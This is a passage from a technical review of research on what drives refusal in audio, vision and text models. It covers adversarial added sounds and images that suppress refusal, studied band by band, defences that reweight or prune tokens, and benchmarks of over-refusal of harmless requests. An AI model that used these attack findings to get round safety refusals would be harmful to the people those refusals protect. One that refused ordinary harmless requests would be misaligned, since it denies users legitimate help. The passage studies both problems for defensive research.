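The researchers also tested each band alone, keeping one band of the added sound and deleting the other seven. Success never exceeded 2%, whichever band they kept. They then restored the bands one at a time on 50 requests, starting with those whose removal had mattered least. Success was 8% with six bands, 28% with seven and 80% with all eight. Restoring them in order of energy gave a similar curve.

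If a sound works only when nearly all of it is present, removing any band will make it fail, so every band will look necessary. This doesn't show that any one band has a special role.

The model can also be influenced through only part of the spectrum. In a pilot with 20 requests, the researchers tested new added sounds confined to about half of the frequencies, chosen at random. These succeeded 86% of the time on average, compared with 95% for sounds with no frequency limit. The dependence on every band therefore seems to be a property of the particular sounds from which the researchers removed bands, rather than a fixed property of the model. One can't distinguish between the two by removing bands from a finished sound.

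### Contiguous, scattered and overall reductions

Deleting a band removes energy and leaves a continuous gap in the spectrum. To separate these effects, Chen and colleagues compared each band with 20 random, scattered removals that matched it in total energy and number of STFT frequency bins. The continuous gap did more damage for every band. The difference was largest at low frequencies and shrank towards the highest frequencies, where both kinds of removal brought success close to zero.

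The effect of removing frequencies therefore depends on whether the gaps are scattered or continuous, as well as on how much is removed. One plausible cause is that each mel band pools neighbouring frequencies, so scattered gaps leave some of the added sound in most bands, while a continuous gap can remove it completely from several. The comparison does not identify one necessary band, because the continuous gap was worse everywhere.

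Another control is weaker evidence than it seems that the location of the removed energy matters. The researchers turned down the whole added sound until it had lost as much energy as a given band contained, and success stayed between 75% and 79%. Deleting a band with the same energy cut success to 29% or less.

But deleting a band changes the signal more than turning the whole signal down to lose the same energy. If a band holds a share $e$ of the energy, deleting it moves the signal by $\sqrt{e}$, relative to the signal's original size, while turning the whole signal down moves it by $1-\sqrt{1-e}$. For the top band, where $e = 0.242$, these distances are 0.49 and 0.13. Across the eight bands, deletion moved the signal 3.8 to 7.3 times as far. The researchers therefore count this control only as a check on loudness. It shows that the attack still works when it is somewhat quieter, so a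 slight loss of volume cannot explain the damage from removing a band.

### ALMGuard's and GRM's bands against random ones

It was unclear from the previous section whether ALMGuard's 48 bands differ from a random 48. Chen and colleagues took the released mask for Qwen2-Audio and weakened the added sound at those frequencies by enough to remove about 10% of its energy. Success fell to 15%. With twenty random masks, matched for width and energy removed, success averaged 17% and ranged from 15.0% to 18.7%.

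The selected mask did about as well as the best random one, and the researchers call the comparison inconclusive. A conclusive result was unlikely. With 20 random masks, even a selected mask that beat all of them would have a one-sided p-value of only 1/21, or about 0.048. Removing almost any tenth of the energy also broke the attack, so a good mask could do little better than a random one.

The researchers ran a 20-request pilot of the selection rule from GRM, the attack study that chose bands by a similar ratio. The rule picked 109 of the 201 frequency bins, and a new added sound confined to those bins succeeded on 15 of the 20 requests (75%). Random selections of the same width averaged 86%, with a range of 75% to 95%. A single request changes the success rate by five percentage points. Unlike GRM's bins, the random ones were scattered, and the scattering test had already shown that this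 kind of difference can matter. The researchers call this pilot inconclusive too.

Neither comparison tested what the original methods were designed to do. Jin and colleagues chose bands in which a protective sound could cause refusals without spoiling transcription. The audit tested whether an attack depends on its own energy in those bands, and a band that works for one purpose may be useless for the other. GRM aimed to keep the model useful while attacking it, but the pilot did not measure usefulness. The results are therefore not evidence that either way of selecting bands fails, but they also don't independently support the idea that ALMGuard found special safety frequencies.

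### Attribution by removal

An ordinary removal test cannot separate the effects of a band's location, width, energy and continuity. No single control separates all four. Bands of equal energy have unequal widths because the added sound is stronger at some frequencies than at others. Removing scattered frequencies can match a band's width and energy, but it changes both location and continuity. A claim about location becomes convincing when the same frequencies stand out under several ways of dividing the spectrum, and also in comparison with randomly placed continuous gaps of the same width and energy.

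Image classifiers present a related difficulty. If a grey square covers a dog's face in a photograph, a classifier may fail because the face is missing or because its training images had no grey squares. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proposed deleting the supposedly important pixels, retraining the model from scratch on the altered images so that its training data includes such deletions, and comparing the loss of accuracy with the loss from deleting random pixels.

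Retraining did not settle the matter. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) found that results were highly sensitive to how and in what order pixels were removed, and *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reported a persistent blurriness bias in the scores. Retraining also would not show which frequency bands the original audio model uses to refuse. A retrained model could learn to refuse from whatever bands remained, which would show only that those bands carry enough information.

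*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) warns that filling a gap with zeros, averages or random noise can create inputs unlike any in the model's training data, so that the measured importance reflects its behaviour on nonsense. A better option is to fill the gap with a sample of what could normally occur there, given the rest of the input. The audit largely avoids the problem of unfamiliar inputs, because deleting part of an added sound brings the recording closer to ordinary speech. An experiment that cuts bands out of the speech itself would be fully exposed to it.

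### How far the audit reaches

The audit's main results cover one attack on one model. The researchers also tried LLaMA-Omni, but it complied with 41% of the harmful requests before they added anything and with 61% afterwards. That gap was too small to compare bands, and the uncertainty range for every band included zero.

On Qwen2-Audio, the broad pattern recurred in 70 requests from a second collection, JailbreakBench, where the top band again mattered most and the band around 1,000 Hz least. Two other collections showed the same order, but the researchers had selected those requests because they responded strongly to band removal, so these results do not independently confirm the pattern.

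Removing a band shifts the backbone's representation of the audio, and attacks were more likely to fail when the shift was larger. This held after the researchers adjusted for the request and the energy removed, and the association was stronger at layer 30 than at the projector. But here too, the larger shift may not be the cause of the failure. When the researchers copied activations from a successful attack into a run with a band removed, the attack succeeded again only if they copied them in the early layers, and removing a control band instead gave much the same result.

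More important for the question of overlap, the audit does not measure task competence for each band. Removing the lowest band of the added sound cut success to 24%, but a real filter that removed everything below 344 Hz would also remove those frequencies from the speech, including the fundamental pitch of most voices. Chen and colleagues did not measure how that would affect comprehension and do not recommend the filter.

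Even the safety result is indirect. Low attack success means that few replies were judged harmful, and confused or irrelevant replies would lower it just as refusals do. The frequencies at which an added sound suppresses refusal may also differ from those the model uses to recognise a harmful request in ordinary speech.

### Removing bands from ordinary speech

Jin and colleagues tested a crude version of the more direct experiment as one of the defences they compared with ALMGuard. They reduced recordings from 16,000 samples per second to 14,000 and then restored the original rate, which removes nearly everything above 7,000 Hz, including any speech there. On Qwen2-Audio, the success rate of the same type of attack fell from 80.8% to 34.8%, while the word error rate rose only from 6.85% to 7.85% and response quality fell from 6.25 to 5.85. The attack settings and judge differed from the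 audit's, and they did not test removing a comparable band elsewhere as a control.

The results for reworded requests are more relevant here because those recordings contain no adversarial sound. Removing the highest frequencies lowered Qwen2-Audio's compliance rate only slightly, from 45.0% to 43.9% on one set of requests and from 47.6% to 45.5% on another. In that model, neither refusal nor transcription seems to depend much on these frequencies in ordinary speech.

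In Qwen2.5-Omni, by contrast, compliance fell from 60.4% to 48.2% on the first set and rose from 77.9% to 85.5% on the second, while response quality barely changed (7.26 to 7.28). Smoothing the waveform, which also weakens high frequencies, gave nearly the same two compliance rates. Changing the input thus changed compliance but had little effect on competence, as partial separation would predict. However, these are single runs, and compliance moved in opposite directions on the two sets. The first set had also been tailored to the undisturbed model, so almost any disturbance might have lowered compliance on it.

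The missing experiment would remove matched bands from ordinary harmful and harmless requests, with no attack involved, and score refusal and several tasks on the same altered speech. Parts of the method are available. *What Did the MLLM Hear?* (2026) describes a procedure that deletes mel-spaced bands from a recording and measures how far the probability of each token in the model's answer falls. If $p$ is a token's original probability and $p^{(b)}$ its probability without band $b$, the band's score is

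$$g_b = \max\left(0,\; p - p^{(b)}\right)$$

For refusal, the experimenter should drop the maximum and keep the sign, because removing a band could also make a model refuse more.

Results for transcription may not hold for other tasks. *EvA* (2026) masked broad frequency ranges in one branch of an audio model and found that the full range worked best on its tests of audio understanding, with no narrow region dominating. Speaker identity may have its own frequency profile. In *Where Does Timbre Hide?*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to recognise 100 English speakers from single bands. Accuracy was 92.1% with 1–4 kHz, 89.3% with 4–8 kHz and still 50.1% with 20–24 kHz. Yet when 45 listeners heard only the sound above 8 kHz, they rated two clips of the same speaker as less alike than full recordings of different speakers. A band can hold information that a classifier can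 extract but listeners don't use, and an audio model may not use it either.

Hearing research offers a way to deal with redundancy, which can hide a band's importance when all the others are present. Yoho, Healy and colleagues (2018), in *Speech-material and talker effects in speech band importance*, divided speech into 21 bands with very steep filters. In one trial a listener heard a target band together with four others picked at random, and in the paired trial only the same four. For sentences by a single talker, listeners repeated 62.7% of key words correctly with the target band and 46.8% without it. The importance of band $b$ is its share of all such gains:

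$$w_b = \frac{P_b - A_b}{\sum_{j=1}^{21}(P_j - A_j)}$$

Here $P_b$ is the average score with the band present and $A_b$ is the average score with it absent. The researchers chose four accompanying bands to keep scores from being near zero or near perfect. They found that the type of speech material, such as sentences or word lists, affected the result more than the individual talker did, although the important frequencies differed between male and female voices. A study of refusal would therefore need varied wording and both male and female voices, whereas the audit's main experiment used one synthetic voice.

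Refusal rates near 0% or 100% can also hide changes in a model's tendency to refuse. Qwen2-Audio complied with only 0.8% of the plain harmful requests, so its refusal rate could stay flat while that tendency changed a good deal. Foo and Lee's refusal margin, read from the first output token, would show such changes. The transcription score should exclude refusals.

Experiments could fill the removed bands with other sound as well as leave them silent. *SpectralBridge* (2026) tests whether audio models use frequencies from 8 to 16 kHz by giving them pairs of clips with the same lower-frequency recording. The clips differ only in an added high-frequency sound, matched for energy, and a further control silences the high band. A similar test of refusal would replace one band of a request with equally strong sound from another recording. If replacing the band had the same effect on refusal as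 silencing it, the unfamiliar gap would be an unlikely cause.

For each band $b$, the experimenter would compare the change in a score, $\Delta_b$, with the average change from $J$ random removals of the same width and energy:

$$E_b = \Delta_b - \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\Delta_{b,j}$$

If one band had a large $E_b$ for refusal and almost none for any task, and another band showed the reverse, that would be strong evidence of separate channels. If the refusal and task values rose and fell together across the spectrum, the channels would be largely shared. If all the values were close to zero, location in the spectrum would matter little for either behaviour.

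Testing eight bands, with 20 random removals for each, would require 168 altered versions of every recording but no model retraining. Chen and colleagues ran their whole audit in fewer than 100 hours of computing time on A100 graphics processors.

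## Which image regions and which words drive refusal

Deleting a frequency band leaves a gap in the sound, and the model may react to the gap itself. Images and text partly avoid this problem. An experimenter can weaken or delete a few visual tokens without changing the pixels, or replace a word with a synonym without changing the request.

### Scaling down visual tokens

Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Token Reweighting for Robust Vision-Language Models*, start from the finding that an image can move a harmful request along the refusal direction, towards the requests a model answers. They measure how far they can push the request back towards refusal by scaling down its visual tokens. They chose this over replacing the image with a written description and comparing the activations, because descriptions are slow to produce and leave out detail.

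Their defence, DTR, gives each visual token a weight between 0 and 1, starting at 1. Let $\alpha$ be the list of weights, $f(x(\alpha))$ the activation at the last token of the reweighted request, and $\mathbf{d}$ the refusal direction, which here points from harmful to harmless. DTR adjusts the weights to reduce

$$L(\alpha) = \frac{f(x(\alpha))\cdot\mathbf{d}}{\|\mathbf{d}\|} + \lambda\,\|f(x) - f(x(\alpha))\|_2$$

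The first term falls as the request moves towards refusal. The second grows as the activation moves away from its original value, which limits the damage to ordinary requests. About four gradient steps are enough, and DTR then deletes the tokens with the lowest weights. When 100 attack queries were compared with 100 harmless ones, the attack queries moved much further towards refusal.

On a LLaVA model with a Llama 2 backbone, DTR cut attack success from 44.4% to 6.3%, averaged over ten kinds of attack. AdaShield, a defence that works through the prompt and does not reweight visual tokens, reached 7.9%. The two differed much more on MM-Vet, a test of ordinary visual skills:

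| Skill | No defence | DTR | AdaShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 50.3 | 50.3 | 36.2 |
| Reading text | 33.4 | 30.6 | 30.9 |
| Mathematics | 29.2 | 23.8 | 18.5 |
| Knowledge | 43.5 | 40.7 | 32.7 |
| Spatial awareness | 36.8 | 39.1 | 31.2 |
| Language generation | 45.0 | 44.4 | 34.4 |

DTR lowered the mathematics score by nearly a fifth, although Jiang and colleagues call its losses in reading, mathematics and knowledge negligible. Reading and mathematics often depend on a few small symbols, so losing a token may matter more there than in recognising an object. The average time per harmless query rose by 10%, from 3.65 to 4.01 seconds. MM-Vet does not test harmless requests that look dangerous, so its scores do not rule out an increase in over-refusal.

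In a test that bears more directly on overlap, the researchers ranked the visual tokens of attack queries by weight and set either the lowest or the highest 20% or 50% to zero. The model refused more often without the low-weight tokens. When the high-weight tokens were zeroed, it often gave harmless replies instead of refusing, presumably because it could no longer tell what the request was about. This resembles the two-way pattern that would best support separate channels. However, DTR had given tokens low weights because reducing them increases refusal, and the test did not zero a random set of tokens for comparison. Some of the images also contained attacker-added signals that ordinary photographs lack.

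The weights also depend on the text. For a photograph of a hand grenade, some tokens received low weights when the text was a request for help making one, but all weights stayed high when it was a request for a description. Which parts of the picture weaken refusal therefore depends on the text, whereas ALMGuard applied one fixed set of bands to every recording.

### Deleting tokens and restoring what they carried

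*SafePTR* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) is a defence that deletes tokens in two early layers of the backbone, layers 7 and 8 in LLaVA-1.5. It compares each token with the activations of a written safety instruction and deletes the 10% of image tokens and the 10% of text tokens that differ most. A parallel pass through the same layers keeps every token and restores some of the lost information to later layers. The researchers measured attack success on FigStep and MM-SafetyBench, two collections of harmful requests with images, and task competence on two visual tests, MM-Vet and MME.

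| Setting | FigStep attack success | MM-SafetyBench attack success | MM-Vet | MME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 51.0% | 52.3% | 30.3 | 1,504 |
| Delete only | 3.8% | 3.1% | 24.5 | 1,428 |
| Delete, then restore | 1.6% | 1.3% | 32.3 | 1,538 |

Deleting tokens alone lowered the MM-Vet score by 5.8 points, so harmless tasks needed some of the information in those tokens. Restoring that information recovered the task scores but did not make the attacks work again. This suggests that early layers pass on the harmful influence, while later layers can still use the same information for the task.

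The paper is unclear about what the defence restores. According to its text, the deleted tokens return, but its formula uses the undisturbed states of the tokens that were never deleted. If the formula is right, the task depended on what the deleted tokens had passed to the others, rather than on the deleted tokens themselves. The 10% quota also applies to harmless pictures, which may contain nothing that weakens refusal. The lost accuracy therefore doesn't show that the tokens responsible for an unsafe reply are also needed for a task on the same image.

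Chen and colleagues attribute unsafe behaviour to a small share of tokens, 0.62% for LLaVA-1.5 on MM-SafetyBench, but their deletion results fit this poorly. Deleting 2.5% of tokens, four times that share, lowered attack success only from 52.3% to 43.6%, while deleting 5% lowered it to 3.3%. Either some important tokens rank well down the list, or the protection depends on disrupting more than the tokens they flagged. Deleting a random 5% of tokens would help distinguish these explanations.

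### Foreground, background and a random control

*Understanding and Mitigating Token-Pruning-Induced Vulnerabilities in VLMs* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) studies pruning methods, which speed up a model by discarding visual tokens, and includes a random control. The table gives results for LLaVA-1.5 with all its visual tokens and with a quarter of them. TRIM keeps the tokens most relevant to the text, and FasterVLM keeps those that receive the most attention in the vision encoder.

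| Visual tokens kept | MM-SafetyBench attack success | ScienceQA | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 59.4% | 69.6 | 36.2 |
| Random quarter | 56.8% | 69.0 | 32.1 |
| TRIM's quarter | 65.9% | 69.5 | 35.7 |
| FasterVLM's quarter | 72.0% | 67.9 | 39.1 |

Keeping a random quarter of the tokens slightly lowered attack success, so the increase under TRIM and FasterVLM depends on which tokens remain, not how many. ScienceQA is a weak test of what a region contributes, since removing three quarters of the tokens at random lowered the score by only half a point. Both methods also kept most or all of the model's competence on MM-Vet, which is more sensitive, while making the model comply with more harmful requests.

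Wang and colleagues explain this through attention, which the model divides among tokens in shares that add up to one. Let $S$ be the total attention score of the tokens with harmful content and $N$ that of the other visual tokens. The harmful share is

$$\rho = \frac{S}{S+N}$$

Pruning methods mostly discard background, which shrinks $N$ and raises $\rho$. Random deletion shrinks both totals by about the same proportion. On this account, the background helps the model refuse by diluting the harmful content.

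To test the idea, the researchers concentrated TRIM's attention more without changing which tokens it kept, and attack success rose from 58% to 65%. ScienceQA accuracy, which they describe as relatively stable, ranged from 60% to 69%, so competence may have changed too. A simpler explanation also fits, since these pruning methods keep the tokens that help a model follow instructions about a picture, and the attacks are such instructions. Wang and colleagues make a related point when they call safety and utility "coupled at the token level".

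Their direct test of regions supports that coupling. Removing the foreground lowered attack success from 59.4% to 50.0% and ScienceQA accuracy from 69.6% to 65.3%, so both harmful compliance and performance on harmless tasks relied on it. Removing the background raised attack success to 65.9% and left accuracy almost unchanged at 69.5%, so the background seems to affect only refusal. However, both background figures match TRIM's to the second decimal place, so this may be the TRIM run under another name and shouldn't count as separate evidence.

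The proposed repair for pruned models also shows how far the two sets of tokens overlap. Restoring some background tokens to TRIM's selection lowered attack success on MM-SafetyBench only from 65.9% to 63.9%. Moving attention away from the ten most suspect tokens lowered it to 53.6%, but also lowered the score on MMBench, another visual test, by 3.7 points. Doing both lowered attack success to 52.8% with no loss on MMBench. Raising the number of suspect tokens from 10 to 20 barely changed attack success (52.2%), but the MMBench score fell from 67.3 to 60.3. A few tokens that weaken refusal can therefore be given less attention with little harm to the task, but the next ones in the ranking are tokens the task needs. The separation is thus partial, at least in LLaVA-1.5, a fairly old model.

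An image can also affect refusal even when no part of it is relevant. In Zhang and colleagues' blank-image experiment, ordinary photographs moved the refusal threshold much as a white canvas did, with a correlation of 0.97 across model settings for one photograph. Preventing later positions from attending to the image tokens removed all or part of the shift in four of the five models tested. A study that deletes an image region should compare the effect with that of deleting an equally large region from a blank image, because some of the effect may come from the presence of image tokens.

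### Harmless requests that sound dangerous

For text, much of the evidence comes from over-refusal. *XSTest* (2023), a test suite by Paul Röttger and colleagues, contains harmless prompts that, like the earlier question about shooting a portrait at night, use words that often signal danger. The study attributes most failures to "lexical overfitting", in which a model reacts to the word and misses the context that makes it safe. Even GPT-4, which rarely failed, declined to give public email addresses for the UK's National Health Service. The Llama 2 models tested refused more of the harmless prompts than the Mistral models did, despite being ten times the size and generally more capable.

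Every prompt in the suite contains such a word, so these failures alone do not prove that the word caused the refusal. The cue may also be less obvious than a dangerous word. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) deleted the explicitly harmful words from harmful training examples and treated the remaining wording as possible triggers. Harmless requests that models refused had activations closer to those of these triggers than harmless requests they answered did. This is a correlation, but it fits Chen and colleagues' finding in *Safety Mirage* about the opening word "Share".

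### Keyword bias in separate safety models

Many services add a safeguard model, a separate classifier that labels a prompt as harmful or safe before the main model answers. Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, tested six of them on six benchmarks. They first found the words most associated with each label $y$ in the training data of one safeguard, WildGuard, by computing for each word $w$

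$$\text{LMI}(w,y) = p(w,y)\,\log\frac{p(y\mid w)}{p(y)}$$

The score is high for words that are common and appear disproportionately under one label. Question words such as "What" and "How" were associated with safe prompts, and instruction words such as "Write" and "Create" with harmful ones.

WildGuard's F1 score was 94.8 on XSTest and 56.9 on OR-Bench, a larger collection of risky-sounding requests. F1 combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of flagged prompts that are harmful. The lower score on OR-Bench came entirely from false alarms. WildGuard caught 99.2% of its harmful prompts, but about three in five of the prompts it flagged were harmless. In the safe training examples, 33.0% of words were safe-associated and 16.5% were harm-associated. The shares were similar in XSTest's safe prompts (29.4% and 13.2%), but OR-Bench's safe prompts had more harm-associated words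 (29.8%) than safe-associated ones (14.6%).

The benchmarks differ in other ways too, so vocabulary may not explain the whole drop. WildGuard also appears to do more than count keywords. It caught 91.5% of XSTest's harmful prompts, even though they contain far more safe-associated words (36.2%) than harm-associated ones (13.5%).

Tasawong and colleagues then tried to remove the keyword effect. They shuffled each prompt's words, which preserves the keywords but destroys most of the meaning, and subtracted part of the shuffled prompt's score from the original prompt's score. At one setting, correcting for harm-associated words raised the share of alarms that were correct from 69.2% to 73.9% but lowered the share of harmful prompts caught from 93.6% to 89.1%. The keywords therefore cause some false alarms but also help the classifier catch some harmful prompts.

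A safeguard model does no other task, so its keyword bias cannot show whether refusal and competence share features. Probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the main model's activations, provide more relevant evidence. *The Illusion of Intent* reports that the ability of such probes to rank harmful prompts above harmless ones (AUROC) fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 after lexical cues were removed. Chance is 0.5, so the probes usually ranked harmless prompts above harmful ones, which suggests that the remaining vocabulary was misleading. However, the model may not use the information that a probe detects.

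### Changing one word in the main model

Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, tested refusal itself in eight language models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. They appended harmful-sounding and neutral words to the same prompts and used the difference in activations to find a direction associated with refusal. They then scored each word by how far it shifted the model's activations in that direction.

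Appending the ten highest-scoring words to harmless prompts that Qwen3.5-4B almost never refused raised refusals by 37 percentage points compared with neutral words. In 98.6% of the refusals, the model treated the added word as part of the request, so the word had changed how the model interpreted the request and had not just triggered a reaction to surface wording.

Synonyms avoid this difficulty. In harmless OR-Bench requests, the researchers replaced the highest-scoring word with a synonym that had no association with harm. Refusals fell by 5 to 29 points, depending on the model. Replacing a word that scored near zero lowered them by only 1 to 5 points. If the synonyms preserved the meaning, the task stayed the same, so the original word affected refusal beyond what it contributed to the task. The researchers used language models rather than people to check that the meaning was the same,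 and a slight softening could explain part of the effect.

This separation does not always hold for harmful requests. The word that contributed most to refusal usually named the harm, and in a quarter of these requests no harmless-sounding word could replace it without changing the meaning, so refusal and understanding depended on the same word.

In Qwen3.5-4B, safety-relevant and task-relevant features seem to separate later in processing. Activations at the word's position mostly reflected which word it was and barely predicted refusal. A shared signal that predicted refusal appeared just before the reply, and late layers wrote most of it. Weakening this signal reduced refusals of harmless requests, while scores on an instruction-following test stayed about the same. These results are consistent with a shared input channel that feeds a more specialised pathway to refusal.

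### Token attribution covers only half of the comparison

Attribution methods estimate how much each word contributes to an output. *EVOREFUSE* (2025) applied a gradient method to Llama 3.1 8B and a request for a "dangerous" cake that could "explode" with flavour at a party. "Dangerous" and "explode" received disproportionate weight, while the party context received little. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) compared three methods on the same model. SHAP, which averages a word's effect over many combinations of the other words, identified refusal-inducing words with an accuracy of 0.82, compared with 0.76 for integrated gradients and 0.71 for removing words.

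Neither result includes a matching ranking of the words that drive the answer. No published study appears to have measured word-level overlap directly by comparing the two rankings on the same requests. One obstacle is that a refused request has no answer to attribute to particular words. Requests that a model refuses about half the time would avoid this problem, because the same words produce both refusals and answers.

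Image studies have a similar gap. DTR, SafePTR and the pruning experiments measure harmful compliance on one set of images and competence on another, so they show a method's average effect on each, but not whether refusal and a task rely on the same patches of a single image.

### The same overlap score means different things

In text, high overlap between the words that drive refusal and the words that drive the answer may show little more than that both behaviours use content words. The request "How do I kill a Python process that will not stop?" has eleven words, but four carry most of the content: "kill", "Python", "process" and "stop". A study might list the three most important words for refusal and the three most important for the answer. Two random lists from all eleven words would share 0.8 words on average, but two lists that contain only content words must share at least two.

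With patches, the overlap score can instead be too low. In a photograph of a bank card, the refusal list might contain tokens from the left half of the card, while the task list contains tokens from the right half. The overlap would be zero, even though both behaviours depend on the card. Grouping tokens by object would largely correct this, although the encoder mixes information across patches.

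A mel band has even less meaning on its own, since it spans the whole recording and contributes to nearly every word. If refusal depended on the word "neighbour" and transcription depended equally on every word, both would still need much the same bands. Complete overlap in the bands they use would therefore show only that both behaviours need intelligible speech. A fairer comparison across modalities would remove the same piece of meaning from each: a word from the text, the moment when it is spoken from the audio, or all the patches showing the object it names from the image.

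## Swapping the text, the image or the voice

An experimenter can also swap a whole channel, for example by changing the picture beside a question or the voice that speaks a request, while keeping the words the same. Unlike most deletions, a swap leaves a complete input that a user might send.

### Ten models, eight images and three questions

In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested ten vision-language models of 2 to 32 billion parameters on combinations of questions and images. For each of 472 harmful intents, they used three questions: the harmful request itself, an unrelated harmless question, and a neutral question asking for the steps of the activity shown in the image. They paired each question with every image condition: no image, a blank image, random noise, an ordinary photograph, a picture of a harmful scene, and the harmful request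 written out as an image in each of three styles. GPT-4o judged whether each reply was a refusal.

The table gives refusal rates averaged over the ten models, calculated from the paper's figures for each. The last row uses the plainest of the three written styles.

| Image | Harmful question | Harmless question | Neutral question |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.6% | 2.6% | not reported |
| Blank | 92.5% | 4.6% | not reported |
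| Ordinary photograph | 95.0% | 13.9% | not reported |
| Harmful scene | 90.9% | 18.0% | 65.3% |
| Harmful request as an image | 89.4% | 29.2% | 87.5% |

Five of the ten models refused more than 90% of harmful questions whatever the image. Li and colleagues name two exceptions. Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused 90.7% of harmful questions without an image and 76.9% with a harmful scene. In about half of the cases where it switched from refusing to complying, it mentioned the picture first. Qwen3-VL-2B refused 85.6% without an image, and any image raised its rate, to as much as 99.3%. GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking could count as a third exception, since a harmful scene lowered its rate from 79.2% to 67.8%. A blank image alone lowered it to 71.8%, so most of that drop did not depend on what the picture showed.

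The choice of intents makes images look less important here. Li and colleagues kept only intents that at least eight of the ten models refused as plain text, so an image could add few refusals. They acknowledge that their conclusions apply only to requests with a strong consensus for refusal.

When a harmless question came with a harmful scene, nine of the ten models refused in under 26% of cases. Qwen3-VL-2B was again the exception, at 41.6%. These low rates are weak evidence that models ignore harm in images, because the right response to a harmless question unrelated to the image is to answer it. Most of the refusals also did not come from the harm, since a harmful scene raised refusals by an average of about 15 points over no image, and an ordinary photograph raised them by about 11. In six models, the refusal rates for the two kinds of picture were within five points of each other. Some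 models may have replied that the photograph did not contain the answer, which a judge could mistake for a refusal.

Without an image, Qwen3-VL-2B refused 85.6% of harmful and 6.1% of harmless questions. By the signal detection formulas given earlier, that is a discrimination $d'$ of 2.61 and a threshold $c$ of 0.24. With an ordinary photograph, it refused 99.3% and 37.1%, so $d'$ was 2.79 and $c$ was −1.06. The photograph made the model refuse much more readily but hardly changed how well it distinguished harmful from harmless questions. This matches what Zhang and colleagues found with blank images.

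With the neutral question, refusal rates for harmful scenes ranged from 10.4% to 93.4% depending on the model. The average was 65.3%, compared with 18.0% when the same pictures accompanied an unrelated question. This limits Li and colleagues' conclusion that refusal depends primarily on the text, because the picture mattered a great deal once the model needed it to answer. If safety-relevant and task-relevant features share a channel, an image should become relevant to refusal when it becomes relevant to the task, as it did here. However, some of the 65.3% could be a reaction to the question itself, since the refusal rate for ordinary photographs with the neutral question is missing.

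### Harmful scenes and harmful words in an image

With the neutral question, every model refused more often when the image contained the written request than when it showed a harmful scene. The models refused 61.7% to 100% of the written requests. InternVL3.5-8B refused 89.2% of the written requests and 57.8% of the scenes. Li and colleagues infer that reading the words activates the safety behaviour the models learned from text. Their experiments on switching off neurons also support this inference.

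However, the two kinds of image differ in how precisely they express the request, since a picture of someone typing at a laptop can't ask for a way to defraud a pensioner as a written sentence can. The written image may draw more refusals because its meaning is clearer, rather than because it consists of words. An experimenter could separate these explanations by asking each model what activity each image shows, then comparing refusals only where the model named the same harmful activity for both versions. Li and colleagues did not test whether the models recognized the activity.

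The three written styles are a partial control because they change only the appearance of the words. With a harmless question, models refused on average 29.2% of the time for plain text, 27.1% for handwriting and 22.3% for a poster design. The difference was larger for Gemma-4-31B, which refused 32.1% of the time for plain text and 13.6% for the poster. Appearance therefore affects refusal, perhaps because the models found the poster harder to read, or because they read it equally well but treated it as part of the scene.

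### The same request as text and as speech

Studies differ on whether speech weakens refusal. *JALMBench* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 audio models and found that they gave harmful answers to plain harmful requests 21.5% of the time in speech and 17.0% in text. *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for speech models, found that refusal rates fell little when such requests were spoken. Gemini-3-Pro refused more often in clear speech (92.1%) than in English text (82.5%). *VoxSafeBench* tested newer models, which may explain the difference between the studies.

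A model's safety behaviours do not all change in the same direction when the input moves from text to speech. When users asked models to repeat, save or reformat credentials such as account numbers, Gemini-3-Pro leaked 23.9% of them in text and 77.7% in clear speech. The same switch made the model stricter about harmful requests, so a single "safety" score for speech would hide the increase in leaks.

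In *Safety for Whom?*, Han, Jeon and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for assistants in wearable devices such as smart glasses. It has 2,902 harmful queries, each paired with a short first-person video. They gave nine models each query as text or as synthesized speech, with the same video in both cases, and asked what the user intended to do, who might be harmed and how. They counted a query as understood if the model named the right action and scored at least three out of five for its answer about the harm.

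Understanding was lower with speech in eight of the nine models. The drop was small for the two closed models (72.1% to 70.7% and 84.4% to 82.8%) and large for VITA-1.5 (26.0% to 13.7%). Only Qwen2.5-Omni-7B improved, from 43.3% to 46.9%. These results show that speech can make harm harder to recognise, but this part of the study did not measure whether the models also refused less.

The score rates recognition of the action and of the harm separately, which helps distinguish mishearing from a narrower failure to recognize harm. VITA-1.5 named the right action 48.6% of the time with text and 33.7% with speech, so it often failed to make out the request at all. Gemma 4 E4B identified the action slightly better with speech than with text (76.0% versus 74.8%) but the harm less well (57.7% versus 62.3%). Speech seems to have impaired its recognition of harm but not its more basic understanding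 of what the user wanted. However, the difference is only a few points, and describing harm is a harder task, so performance on it may simply drop first when the input is less clear.

### Emotion, accent and age

In *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2025) kept the words and speaker fixed and changed the emotion. They synthesized 520 harmful requests in a neutral tone and in five emotions at three intensities each, then played the 8,320 recordings to ten models. At least three annotators had to agree on the emotion and intensity of each emotional recording.

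MiniCPM-o-2.6 showed the clearest effect. It gave harmful answers to 3.3% of the 520 requests when the voice was neutral and 16.9% when it was very angry. Low and medium anger had almost no effect. In Qwen2.5-Omni, no emotion made a difference, and no single emotion was the most harmful across models.

In Feng and colleagues' own figures, five of the ten models gave the largest number of harmful answers at medium emotional intensity, although the paper reports that most models did. The margin was often very small. Qwen2-Audio, for example, gave 18 harmful answers at medium intensity and 13 at high intensity. The evidence that emotion matters in some models is much stronger than the evidence that moderate emotion has a special effect.

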